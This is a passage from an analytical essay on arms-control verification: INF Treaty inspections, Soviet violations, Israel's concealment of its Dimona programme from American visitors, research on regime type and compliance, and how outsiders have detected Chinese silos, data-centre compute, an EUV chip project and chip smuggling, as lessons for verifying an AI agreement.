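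Short-notice inspections made it risky to bring missiles back. According to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, the visiting side gave at least 16 hours' notice of a visit but could wait until its team had landed before naming the site. The host then had one hour to stop missiles and launchers from leaving that site, and nine hours to get the team there. Each side could make 20 such visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, or 185 altogether. Only the hosts could take photographs, using the visitors' cameras, and each side could keep a copy.

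The inspectors could visit only declared sites. If the Soviet Union had kept missiles anywhere else, the inspectors would have had no right to go there.

The permanent monitoring took place at Votkinsk, near the Urals, where the Soviets had assembled the SS-20. The town had been closed to foreigners, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. Up to 30 Americans could now stay there, watching the factory gate day and night and patrolling the perimeter. The plant still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed but that looked much like the SS-20 from outside, so American engineers used a scanner at the gate that could tell the two missiles apart inside a closed canister without revealing how the SS-25 was built. The Soviets still worried about the scanner, and later complained that its images were a few centimetres larger than agreed.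 Soviet inspectors had the same rights at a former Pershing plant in Magna, Utah.

The inspections ended on 31 May 2001, as the treaty specified. By then the United States had carried out 851 inspections, and the Soviet Union and its successor states had carried out 540. Both sides had equal inspection rights, but the Soviet side had over four times as many facilities subject to inspection.

### The first step, in Stockholm

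The Soviet Union had accepted more limited inspections a year earlier. In September 1986 it signed the Stockholm Document, an agreement on military exercises, with the United States and 33 European countries. Any signatory could demand to send four officers to inspect a large exercise, and the host could not refuse. Countries in opposing alliances could make only one such inspection a year. The American inspection agency's official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan 1993), records five in 1987, only one of them by the United States.

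These visits revealed little, but the Soviet leaders had argued hard over whether to allow them. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Oleg Grinevsky, who headed the Soviet team at the European security talks, said that inspections would also let the Soviets learn about American forces. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would discover how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions in Europe were, and "see all that shame". Khrushchev had refused Open Skies partly to hide weakness, but this time the politicians outvoted the marshal.

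### Two rounds of talks

Coe and Vaynman use the INF negotiations to test their theory that arms control fails when inspections would reveal too much. Each side needed inspectors because satellites could not track mobile missiles, and the two sides had to decide how much the inspectors would see.

In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviets refused because they believed the Americans would use them to "discover the strengths, weaknesses, and vital characteristics of Soviet weapons". In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans worked out a narrower scheme with access to only one factory, and the Soviets agreed. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the deal became possible once both governments judged the risk to their secrets to be small.

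The comparison is imperfect because the two sides disagreed about more than inspections in 1983. The Soviets walked out of the talks that autumn as the first Pershing II missiles were arriving in West Germany, and they might have done so whatever the Americans had proposed on verification.

By the spring of 1987 the two sides had almost swapped positions on inspections. Savranskaya and Blanton write in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that in late March the Soviets proposed inspections well beyond what Washington was then willing to accept. Yuli Vorontsov, who led the Soviet delegation, pointed out that the Americans wanted inspectors only at the factory gates, while the Soviets would let them inside.

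This was awkward for the Americans, who had begun to think about what Soviet visitors might learn about stealth aircraft, radar and manufacturing methods. Even some supporters of arms control disliked the thought of "Soviets crawling around our most sensitive production facilities". The CIA recommended against any on-site inspections. Officials nicknamed the old American demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let the Soviets inspect a breakfast cereal factory. In November 1987, with the other terms settled, the Americans were still trying to exclude some of their own sites from inspection.

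Some of the Soviet offers were probably bluffs, like several American ones before them. But the papers of Vitaly Kataev, a senior arms control official in Moscow, show that the Soviets were already working on serious proposals for factory inspections in the autumn of 1986. Savranskaya and Blanton trace the final treaty to the "any time and place" idea, but Coe and Vaynman say that the negotiators abandoned that idea. The limits Richter describes support Coe and Vaynman's account.

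### Why Moscow agreed

Coe and Vaynman's account does not explain why the Soviet leaders changed their assessment. The scanner at Votkinsk helped with one problem at one factory, but it cannot explain the vote on Stockholm. Soviet secrets were about as valuable in 1986 as in 1983, and the main difference was in who was judging the risk.

Gorbachev, who became leader in March 1985, thought the arms race was dangerous and ruinous. In January 1986 his future adviser Anatoly Chernyaev summed up Gorbachev's reasoning in his diary: "no one will attack us even if we disarm totally". Gorbachev therefore had much less to fear from inspectors than Khrushchev, who had feared a first strike. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later described the old resistance to inspection as "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". Inspections also gave Gorbachev more oversight of a military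 that often misled its own leaders.

Gorbachev could also overrule his generals more easily than an American president could have overruled the Senate. In April 1987 he and Shevardnadze agreed to include the SS-23, a new missile that the Soviet military insisted was outside the treaty's range limits. They kept Akhromeyev out of the meeting until they had made the concession. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". A few weeks later Mathias Rust, a West German amateur pilot, flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed in central Moscow, which gave Gorbachev an excuse to replace Sokolov. Gorbachev's concentrated power made it easier to admit inspectors, but earlier leaders had used the same power to keep them out for decades, and a later one could do so again.

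Glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of greater public openness, was only beginning when the Politburo accepted inspections, so it does not easily explain the decision. *Glasnost and Secrecy in the Soviet Military* (Tsypkin, 1990) found that the General Staff was still censoring the press three years after the treaty, and that no law defined state secrets. American officers were inspecting Soviet missile bases while Soviet newspapers could not report freely on them. The treaty therefore did not require an open society, although it may have required a leader who was prepared to move towards one.

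Economic strain gave Gorbachev a reason to want a deal, and accepting inspections was one of the terms. According to Brookings (2016), he questioned why so much money should go to the military when the economy was in such a dire state. But the economy had also been in trouble under his predecessors, who had chosen to prepare for a long confrontation.

The missiles were also worth less to Moscow than one would guess from their numbers. By the mid-1970s, the General Staff had concluded from its studies that a nuclear war in Europe would make the planned Soviet advance impossible. The Pershing II frightened Soviet leaders so much that Gorbachev called it "a gun pressed to our temple". The Soviets gave up more than twice as many missiles as the Americans, but the deal was better for them than it appeared, and it left them with less reason to cheat.

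A total ban is also simpler to check than a limit. Inspectors checking a limit have to know how many missiles exist, whereas under a ban one confirmed missile is a violation, and there are no legal bases or training exercises to hide it in. This helps to explain why the Americans could accept modest inspections at the end of 1987, but not why the Soviets came to accept inspection. Reagan had proposed eliminating the missiles in 1981, and the Soviets had turned him down. They agreed in principle to intrusive inspection at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, when the two sides were still planning to keep 100 warheads each outside Europe, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The complete ban came in July 1987.

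Gorbachev's arrival is therefore the most convincing explanation, and the economy and the Pershing missiles gave him his motives. This is only mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to repeat the success, because other governments had little influence over who led the Soviet Union.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The most notorious Soviet violation of the period was of another treaty, the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty restricted missile defences and allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. A radar deep inside the country could help direct a nationwide defence. In 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia, pointing across Soviet territory.

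For years, Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space. In October 1989, Shevardnadze admitted that it broke the treaty. Tsypkin considers it very important that a civilian made the admission, since the military had argued against it. The radar was so large that secrecy did little to prevent its detection, even without inspectors. But the closed system could hold out against overwhelming evidence for six years, with no parliament or press able to force an answer.

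### The missing SS-23s

The Soviet Union had another secret, which inspectors missed even though they were in the right countries to find it. Before signing the INF Treaty, it had supplied some SS-23 missiles to its allies without telling the Americans. In 1990, after the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe, East Germany disclosed that it had some of the missiles. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have them as well.

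American teams had been inspecting Soviet bases in East Germany and Czechoslovakia since 1988, but they could inspect only the sites on the Soviet list, and these missiles belonged to the allied armies. The treaty covered only American and Soviet missiles, so it is arguable whether keeping them broke it, but Washington had good reason to complain of bad faith. West Germany also had missiles that the treaty did not cover, but everyone knew about them, and before the treaty was signed Chancellor Helmut Kohl had publicly promised to scrap them. Richter reports that the various allies destroyed their missiles between 1991 and 2002, outside the treaty's inspection system.

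The Soviets also concealed how far the SS-23 could fly. They had tested it to 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit. Savranskaya and Blanton found a paper from October 1987 in Kataev's files that put its real range at up to 600 kilometres in a modified version. The paper recommended not telling the Americans. The concealment made little difference, because George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, had already pressed Gorbachev into including the missile. The Soviet Union destroyed 239 SS-23s.

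### The collapse of the treaty

In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty banned. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, including one about American missile-defence launchers in Romania. The United States later said that Russia had deployed the missile. It withdrew in August 2019, and the treaty ended.

The inspections had stopped 13 years before the accusation, so American intelligence had to detect the missile without them. They probably would not have helped much, because they had covered declared sites and the gate of one Russian factory, which made ballistic rather than cruise missiles. But they might have made it easier to convince others. NATO as a whole did not formally endorse the American charge until December 2018, more than four years after Washington made it public. Egel and Vaynman (2021),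 in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that a government can show allies and adversaries what it learns through a treaty without revealing its intelligence sources. Without inspections, Washington had to ask its allies to rely largely on evidence it was reluctant to publish.

### Did the cheating pay?

Critics of arms control had long argued that violations of this kind favour the less open side. Senator Malcolm Wallop made the case in a 1983 article, now in the Reagan Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983), that the national security adviser passed to Reagan. Wallop thought that dictatorships used arms control to gain strength while democracies used it to calm their fears of war. A democratic leader who has staked a reputation on a treaty finds it painful to admit a violation. The evidence may not persuade the public, and the leader then has to propose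 a burdensome response. A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books concluded that compliance was a bigger problem than verification.

The consultant Joseph Douglass attacked the INF Treaty while the Senate was considering it. In Reason's *Trust But Verify*, he argued that the Soviets could build or store missiles where inspectors had no right to go. He also suggested that the SS-20 might not exist, because the Americans had seen only canisters and sheds. That suggestion proved wrong. The Soviets destroyed 654 SS-20s, about one and a half for every launcher the Pentagon had counted. Roland Lajoie, the first head of the American inspection agency, took a team to see a missile destroyed at Kapustin Yar in August 1988. He recalls in *The INF Treaty* that his inspectors had complete access beforehand. But Douglass was right about undeclared sites, as the SS-23s later showed.

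Another critique, *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* in the Los Angeles Times in January 1988, argued that the treaty relied too visibly on inspectors and that the administration had included so many inspections for political reasons. Reagan had spent years telling Americans that the Soviets cheated on earlier treaties and that nobody could verify them, so his own treaty had to look different. This is Krass's point about domestic politics again, since the inspections had to satisfy American voters as well as find missiles.

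Wallop's prediction about democratic hesitation fits some of what followed. The United States stayed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty throughout the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, and in the INF Treaty for five years after accusing Russia of violating it. Egel and Vaynman see this patience as mostly sensible. If Washington had insisted on settling every violation before signing anything new, there would have been no INF Treaty, because the Soviets did not admit that the radar was a violation until two years after the INF Treaty was signed.

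None of the violations gave Moscow a decisive advantage, either. The Soviets never finished the radar and later dismantled it. The allies had few SS-23s, and Soviet forces kept control of any nuclear warheads for them. Russia's cruise missile threatened Europe, but Russia could already threaten Europe with missiles launched from ships and aircraft, which the treaty did not restrict. In return, American inspectors watched the Soviet Union destroy an entire class of weapons.

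This is a good reply for nuclear weapons, because each side had thousands of other warheads and could tolerate a modest amount of cheating. It would be much weaker for an agreement under which a single successful violation could change the balance of power.

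## Dimona: a democracy that deceived inspectors

Israel's nuclear programme in the 1960s suggests that a country can hide weapons work without being a closed society. Israel had competitive elections and opposition parties, and its newspapers could print most things, though a military censor could stop stories about defence. It built nuclear weapons with plutonium from Dimona, a site in the Negev desert, while American scientists visited about once a year and reported no sign of a weapons programme.

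Much of the documentary record comes from the historian Avner Cohen and from William Burr of the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University that gets government papers declassified.

### The reactor and the plant beneath it

In 1957 France secretly agreed to help Israel build a nuclear complex with a reactor and a six-storey underground plant for separating plutonium from the reactor's used fuel. Without such a plant, the reactor could not supply plutonium for a bomb. Very few people in either country knew about it, according to Cohen and Burr (2025) in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*.

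Construction began early in 1958, and American intelligence took almost three years to recognise what was being built. CNN's *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program* (2026) recounts that in 1960 an American diplomat riding in an Israeli helicopter noticed the site and asked about it, and his escort called it a "textile factory". Henry Gomberg, a University of Michigan physicist advising Israel's atomic energy commission, provided the decisive evidence. He concluded from conversations with Israeli scientists and officials that they had a large secret project, and told the American ambassador. A CIA post-mortem, described in the National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed*, found that clues had been available from France, Norway and Israel since April 1958 but had been lost in the bureaucracy.

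Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told parliament on 21 December 1960 that Dimona was a research reactor serving industry, agriculture, health and science. An American intelligence committee had already reported on 2 December that the project included a plutonium separation plant. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen 2024) calls this the only known American intelligence report to state the plant's existence correctly and without hedging. Until at least 1967, later estimates treated the plant as something Israel had not yet decided on. Nobody has explained how those estimates came to omit the finding, though the committee may have shared it with too few people.

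### What the visitors could see

American teams visited Dimona in May 1961 and again in 1962. In 1963 President Kennedy pressed Ben-Gurion and his successor, Levi Eshkol, to accept a visit every six months. An American memorandum of that year, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*, estimated that operators would change the reactor's fuel about every two years for research, but about every six months to produce as much plutonium for weapons as possible. If visits were annual, Israel could remove a whole load of fuel between them. The memorandum added that the IAEA's minimum for such a reactor was two inspections a year, with far more complete controls than Israel would allow. Eshkol agreed only to "periodic" visits.

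In late 1964 the State Department sought better terms: at least two days on the site, full access to the reactor and its operating records, independent measurements, and a check on where any plutonium had gone. Eshkol refused these terms as a threat to Israeli sovereignty and insisted that the Americans come as "invited guests of Israel". Washington did not push back, as Cohen and Burr describe in *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans’ Noses* (2021).

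The American team that came in January 1965 had ten hours on a Saturday. The hosts ended the visit in the late afternoon, before the team had seen inside every building. The team still thought it had seen enough and reported "no near-term possibility of a weapons development program", but Israel completed the underground plant that year.

Israel's cover story was plausible. From 1961 Dimona's director, Manes Pratt, presented the site as a training centre for a country that would one day build nuclear power stations. In 1964 his staff showed the visiting scientists an empty space where they had planned a small separation plant, and said they had postponed the plant indefinitely. In 1965 the Israelis said work had slowed because of an American offer of a reactor for desalinating seawater. Work really had slowed, which made the explanation easier to believe. Cohen and Burr think the scientists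 should have asked why a small country would build a large and costly "interim" reactor before it had approved any plan for nuclear power.

The staff also spent weeks preparing the site before each visit. Anonymous Israelis told the American journalist Seymour Hersh, for his 1991 book, that the visitors saw a fake control room whose dials hid what the reactor was doing. CNN reports that in a 2024 Israeli television documentary, the former head of an intelligence agency that supported the project said officials walled off the lift to the underground plant. Still, Eshkol told senior ministers in September 1963 that he was afraid the Americans would find the plant.

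### The visit of April 1967

In February 1967 several Israeli sources told the American embassy that Israel had finished or was about to finish a separation plant at Dimona, that the reactor was running at full capacity, and that Israel could assemble a weapon in six to eight weeks. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted the timetable but found some of the claims plausible, and urged that the next inspection team investigate them. It is unknown whether the team heard about them.

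The team arrived in late April. Its *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1967) states that Dimona had no separation plant "in existence or under construction". The team calculated that the reactor had produced less than a third of its possible output since the previous visit. It asked to wipe surfaces for traces of radioactive material, but the hosts refused, saying the original agreement ruled out instruments, photographs and sampling. It had no time to open the containers that would have shown whether more uranium had arrived, but believed the Israelis when they said none had. It also asked whether the French firm Saint-Gobain was designing a separation plant for Israel. The Israelis said no, although Saint-Gobain had already supplied a plant, which was hidden underground.

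The Americans did note that the fuel at Dimona contained about 11 kilograms of plutonium, and they warned that Israel could build a separation plant in 12 to 18 months. But they were watching for a decision that Israel had already made ten years earlier. About a month later, as war with its Arab neighbours approached, Israel secretly assembled two or three nuclear devices.

Edwin Kintner, a nuclear engineer who visited Dimona at least twice in the late 1960s, still could not believe in 1994 that the inspectors had been deceived. In Cohen and Miller (1994), *Phone Interview with Edwin Kintner by Avner Cohen and Marvin Miller*, he insists that his team went wherever it liked and says, "Now I don't think I'm quite that dumb." He remembered climbing down into a waste tank with a Geiger counter, which is hard to reconcile with the ban on instruments recorded in 1967. His memory for dates and colleagues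 was poor, so the documents are a more reliable source on the rules.

Kintner's reasons for confidence are still worth taking seriously. The CIA had shown him satellite photographs so sharp that he could count roof tiles, and he thought a separation plant would need shafts, shielding and tanks that someone would notice. He also recalled a film that showed used fuel on its way to a French ship, and he remembered the CIA confirming that a ship had unloaded such material in France. But according to Cohen and Burr, Israel never sent any used fuel back.

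Hersh reported that CIA photo analysts had concluded by 1960 that Israel was digging a hole for a separation plant, and had tried to measure how much earth was coming out. Floyd Culler, who led the inspection teams from 1966 to 1968, told Hersh that he should have been given this information but never was. If Hersh is right, the US government sent inspectors to look for a plant without telling them that its own analysts thought they had seen the excavation. Unlike the inspectors in Iraq in 1991, the Dimona inspectors had neither their own side's best intelligence nor free access.

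### How the visits ended

By early 1969 senior Pentagon officials believed that Israel had nuclear weapons or was very close to having them. Their documents, published by Burr and Cohen (2014), show they wanted to press Israel to stop, if necessary by delaying the delivery of Phantom fighter jets. David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, warned in July that failing to do so "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel". President Nixon refused to use the jets as leverage. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, wrote on a draft memo that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself".

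The last team visited that same month. The Israelis restricted it so tightly that the American ambassador asked Golda Meir, the new prime minister, for another visit, but he did not get one. The team came home convinced that their own government was "not prepared to support a real 'inspection' effort".

Nixon met Meir alone on 26 September 1969, and no record of their conversation has surfaced. Later papers suggest that Meir promised not to test a weapon or announce one, and that Nixon stopped pressuring Israel in return, according to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006). The White House then dropped the inspection visits to Dimona without telling the officials who arranged them, one of whom was still trying to schedule the next in June 1970. In 1975 the State Department declined to tell Congress it was certain that Israel had the bomb, although American intelligence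 was convinced that it did.

Dimona differs from Biopreparat in two ways that limit what we can conclude from it. First, Israel misled an ally and broke its assurances, but it violated no arms treaty, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968 and Israel has never joined. Second, without a treaty, the visitors had no legal right to see anything and depended on Israel, which could shorten their visits.

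The United States, which was doing the monitoring, also came to prefer that the program stay secret. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state punishes any violation it detects, but Nixon could tolerate an Israeli bomb as long as nobody had to acknowledge it. Shymanska (2018), in *Regime type and US response to nuclear weapons programs*, argues that the United States tends to coerce undemocratic nuclear powers and spare democratic partners as a deliberate strategy, not simply out of bias. A rival of Israel's with the same access would surely have pushed harder for the second day and the samples. The case is good evidence that a democracy can hide a large installation from competent visitors, but weaker evidence that it could hide one from an enemy.

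### What openness contributed

Israel's openness did help outsiders, mostly through private conversation. Gomberg learned of the project because he could talk to Israeli scientists as a foreign consultant, whereas few Soviet scientists could have met him. The February 1967 sources gave the embassy an essentially correct account within about two years of the plant's completion. This was a success for societal verification, but Washington did not act on the account.

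The public learned about the underground plant at Dimona from Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who lost his job there and left Israel with about sixty photographs of the plant and of models of weapons. London's *Sunday Times* published his account on 5 October 1986, some twenty years after Israel began producing plutonium at Dimona. Israeli agents had already abducted him in Italy. A court convicted him of treason and espionage, and he served 18 years in prison. Vanunu had to go to a foreign newspaper, and his punishment would have discouraged most of his colleagues from doing the same.

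A crude calculation suggests that Israelis were still more likely to talk than Soviet citizens. The 1967 visitors put Dimona's workforce at about 1,200. Over the 21 years from the plant's completion to Vanunu's disclosure, that is one public leak in about 25,000 person-years. The Soviet programme had perhaps 40,000 people over the 16 years from Biopreparat's founding to Pasechnik's defection, or one comparable leak in 640,000 person-years. The Israeli rate is about 25 times higher. But one leak from each programme is almost no data, and most employees in both did not know the full secret. Counting only those who did could shrink or reverse the difference.

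Israel probably protected the secret more by keeping its programme small and putting the incriminating part underground than by censorship. Even at the higher Israeli rate, a programme of 40,000 people would have produced a leaker like Vanunu about every eight months.

The Israeli government still neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. Israel National News' *Study* (2026) cites satellite images of extensive new construction at Dimona and an estimate that Israel has about 90 warheads.

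### The statistics on regime type

One case is enough to refute the claim that democracies always fail to hide things, but not to estimate how often they succeed. Political scientists have compared larger numbers of states, but mostly to answer related questions.

The best-studied of these questions is who tries to build nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks (2014), in *Making It Personal*, note that "study after study" had found little or no effect of regime type. They argue that those studies went wrong by grouping all non-democracies together. Personalist dictatorships, where one leader holds most of the power, should want the weapons more, because the leader fears being overthrown and few people can object. The teaching site PoliSciData reports their result as statistically significant, with personalist regimes more likely to pursue nuclear weapons than any other type. Saddam Hussein's Iraq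 fits the description. However, a statistically significant effect can still be small, and so few countries have ever had a weapons programme that recoding two or three of them could affect the result. The result also doesn't show which regimes are more likely to hide their weapons.

Fuhrmann and Berejikian (2012) distinguish states that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and cheat from those that pursue weapons outside it. They argue that democracies are more likely to stay outside because their leaders face more constraints at home, and they test this statistically on all countries with active weapons programmes. Israel and India stayed outside, while Iraq, Libya and North Korea joined and cheated. But Pakistan and apartheid South Africa also built their weapons outside the treaty, and with so few cases these exceptions matter a lot. If the argument is right, partners can infer more from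 a democracy's signature than from an autocracy's, and lists of treaty violators contain few democracies partly because the democracies that wanted weapons never signed.

Findings conflict on whether democracies generally keep their agreements, and Kiesow Cortez calls the research on democracies and cooperation inconclusive. Some of it finds that democracies comply more with environmental agreements, but Beth Simmons found in 2000 that they were less likely to comply with Article VIII, one of the International Monetary Fund's rules. Rickard (2010) found in *Democratic differences* that democracies also vary a good deal in how well they keep trade agreements. None of these agreements resembles an arms treaty. Tariffs are public, so a study of them can measure willingness to comply but reveals little about secrecy.

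Work on security has mostly measured attitudes or expectations. According to a summary by the Peace Research Center Prague, Tobias Risse found that democracies support conventional arms control whoever proposes it, but nuclear arms control only when other democracies lead. But a government can support a treaty and then break it. In *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation*, Schmid describes a survey experiment with 2,000 senior bureaucrats in ten countries, which he justifies by saying that nobody had systematically investigated whether autocracies comply less. Bureaucrats' answers may predict how an agency will handle an ordinary regulation, but the people who ran Dimona or Biopreparat would not have answered such a survey honestly.

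None of these studies measures detection or counts leaks, so they neither directly support nor refute the claim that violations by closed states are harder to discover.

### Violations missing from the data

Any attempt to measure detection would have the same problem as the existing studies, because a dataset can include only the violations that somebody has discovered. Suppose democracies commit 10 violations and autocracies commit 20, and outsiders discover 8 from each group. A researcher using that dataset would conclude that regime type makes no difference, although the autocracies cheated twice as often and hid a much larger share of their violations.

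The error could also run the other way. Democracies often have powerful friends, and Washington's handling of Dimona suggests that such friends may decline to record what they know. Even openly known violations sometimes go unpunished. Kaplow (2015) argues that enforcing states look at which other nonproliferation agreements a violator belongs to when judging whether punishment would change its behaviour. Counts of official findings or sanctions therefore partly reflect these political judgements.

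Historians know about the Soviet and Iraqi programmes in such detail because the Soviet Union collapsed and Iraq lost a war. They know about Dimona from a whistleblower, from Israelis who talked late in life, and from the declassified files of another democracy. Deception by a closed regime that stays in power, wins its wars and has no defectors would hardly appear in the data. Someone compiling a dataset in 1985 would have listed Iraq as a treaty member in good standing and counted it as evidence that personalist dictatorships keep their nuclear agreements.

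## China: what outsiders have discovered and what they have missed

China is the closed society that matters most for an agreement on AI. Its government has neither collapsed nor lost a war, so historians cannot read its secret files as they have read Soviet and Iraqi ones. But outsiders have discovered several things that China kept quiet, and we can ask how long each discovery took and what gave the secret away. None of these secrets broke an arms treaty, so they show how well China conceals things in general, and it would presumably try harder to conceal a treaty violation.

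### Silos in the desert

In the summer of 2021, researchers using unclassified satellite images found three fields of missile silos under construction in the deserts of northern China, with room for 320 missiles. China then had about 20 working silos. According to Korda's *Eyes in the Sky* (2026), the search began when his colleague Hans Kristensen matched a short military video from Chinese state television to satellite images. This led him to a previously unknown training area where the army was building new kinds of silo under inflatable domes. The domes, which resemble winter covers for tennis courts, kept out the weather and hid the work from satellites, but they were distinctive enough that other researchers could search for more of them.

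Decker Eveleth, an incoming student at the Middlebury Institute in California, found about 120 construction sites near Yumen. In *Chinese ICBM Silos*, Lewis and Eveleth (2021) credit the discovery to images from the satellite company Planet, which photographed the area almost daily at a resolution of 3 metres, just enough to recognise a dome. Sharper images cover only about 30 square miles each, and the sites were spread over 700, so they think nobody could have found the sites with those images alone.

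| Field | Silos first reported | Construction began | Made public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | about 120 | March 2020 | 30 June 2021 | 15 months |
| Hami | 110 | March 2021 | 26 July 2021 | 4 to 5 months |
| Hanggin Banner | at least 29 | mid-May 2021 | 12 August 2021 | 3 months |

*New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021) gives the dates and counts for Hami. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute identified the third field from European Space Agency images. The delay in discovery shrank quickly once people knew what to look for, though Yumen was also harder to spot at first because most of the work there came after February 2021 and the earliest sites had solid roofs instead of domes.

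These delays measure how long the public took to find out. American intelligence may have known earlier, since the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency predicted in May 2019 that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade.

It is also unclear how hard China was trying to hide the fields. A July 2021 New York Times story, *A 2nd New Nuclear Missile Base for China*, described the silos as "clearly being built to be discovered". The Foreign Ministry said only that it was not aware of the situation at Hami. The discovery is good evidence that a closed state cannot build something this large without outsiders noticing, but it is weaker evidence of what outsiders would notice if the state tried its best to hide the work.

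The images also don't show how many silos hold missiles, which is the most important question. Lewis suspects that China moves a small number of missiles among many silos so that an attacker cannot tell which to hit. The United States considered such a scheme in the late 1970s, with 4,600 shelters for 200 missiles, and China reportedly dug shallow fake silos in the past. In December 2025 the Pentagon said that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the new silos. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, writes that his team had watched the fields regularly but could not confirm this from commercial images. He suspects that the Pentagon relied on spies or intercepted signals.

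### Measuring a data centre from its cooling

Large AI data centres are about as easy to spot as silo fields, and their contents are similarly hard to see. Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The research group Epoch AI estimated its capacity in November 2026.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, first examined the site's cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the number, type and size of the cooling units on a roof indicate how much power the computers inside can draw. The researchers excluded one of Horinger's three zones because it had few cooling towers and AI servers would overheat there. Four buildings elsewhere on the site could together support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Images of water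 vapour above a tower and coloured smears where fans were turning showed that some of the buildings were in use, and the researchers judged that three of the four were running.

Satellite images could not show which chips were inside, so Cottier and Bye worked from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips went into service four months after Huawei sold them. They estimated that the site held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. Together, these would have the AI computing capacity of 81,000 H100 chips from the American company Nvidia, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 36,000 and 141,000. The 81,000 figure is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

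The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, but even the top is far below Colossus 2. The estimate is therefore precise enough to compare the two countries' largest sites, but would be much less useful for checking whether Horinger had exceeded a limit of, say, 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The estimate also relied on information that China had made public. An official ceremony marked the start of work in 2023, so outsiders didn't have to discover the site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses a local government announcement to date the completion of one building, and a reported figure for how full the area's server racks are. Without such publications, outsiders could still estimate the power supply, but they would know less about what it was running. If Huawei had secretly filled a building with Nvidia's more efficient chips, the same cooling could support considerably more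 computing.

### The chip machine in Shenzhen

A secret engineering project may fit inside one building, where satellite images would not reveal it. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits on the most advanced chips. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, has ever sold these machines, and it has never sold one to China.

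The prototype fills most of a factory floor in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. Former ASML engineers helped build it, and the project gave recruits identity cards in false names. One veteran found old colleagues working there under aliases and had instructions to use those names. Nobody outside the compound was supposed to know what they were building, or even that they were there. Huawei, which coordinates the wider effort, keeps its teams apart so that few employees know the full scope of the work. Many staff on its chip teams sleep at work during the week, and those with sensitive tasks have limited use of their phones.

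The government launched its wider drive for independence in chips about six years before the Reuters story appeared in December 2025. The team finished the prototype early in 2025. That April, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may yet be right about a machine good enough for a factory, because the prototype had still not made a working chip by December. The government was aiming for a working chip by 2028, and people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. But ASML, which knew more about these machines than any other company, had given no public hint that a Chinese one was already producing the right kind of light.

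The secret came out because two people with knowledge of the project described it to Reuters. Several others confirmed parts of the story or supplied details about Huawei and the recruitment drive. Public records supported their accounts. A team under ASML's former head of light-source technology had filed eight patents in 18 months, a state institute was advertising "uncapped" salaries for researchers in the field, and old ASML equipment was on sale at Chinese auctions. These records alone would not have proved that a prototype existed, but a reporter who had heard about one could use them to test the story.

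Part of the affair took place in the Netherlands, an open society, where Huawei's recruiters had been approaching ASML employees since at least 2020. European privacy law limits how far ASML can keep track of people who leave. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) mentions a China watcher who called the affair a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities.

If the "thousands of engineers" in the wider effort were 5,000 people working for six years, there was one public disclosure in 30,000 person-years. That is close to the rate for Dimona and about twenty times the rate for the Soviet germ weapons programme, so Chinese engineers may be more likely to talk than Soviet ones were. But the headcount is a guess. The machine also broke no agreement, so the sources may have been less afraid than people exposing a treaty violation would be. The leak may have suited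 Beijing, which had an interest in showing that Western export controls were failing. The comparison also leaves out any Chinese project whose staff all kept quiet.

### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have brought in large numbers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total AI computing capacity and roughly eight times the capacity at Horinger.

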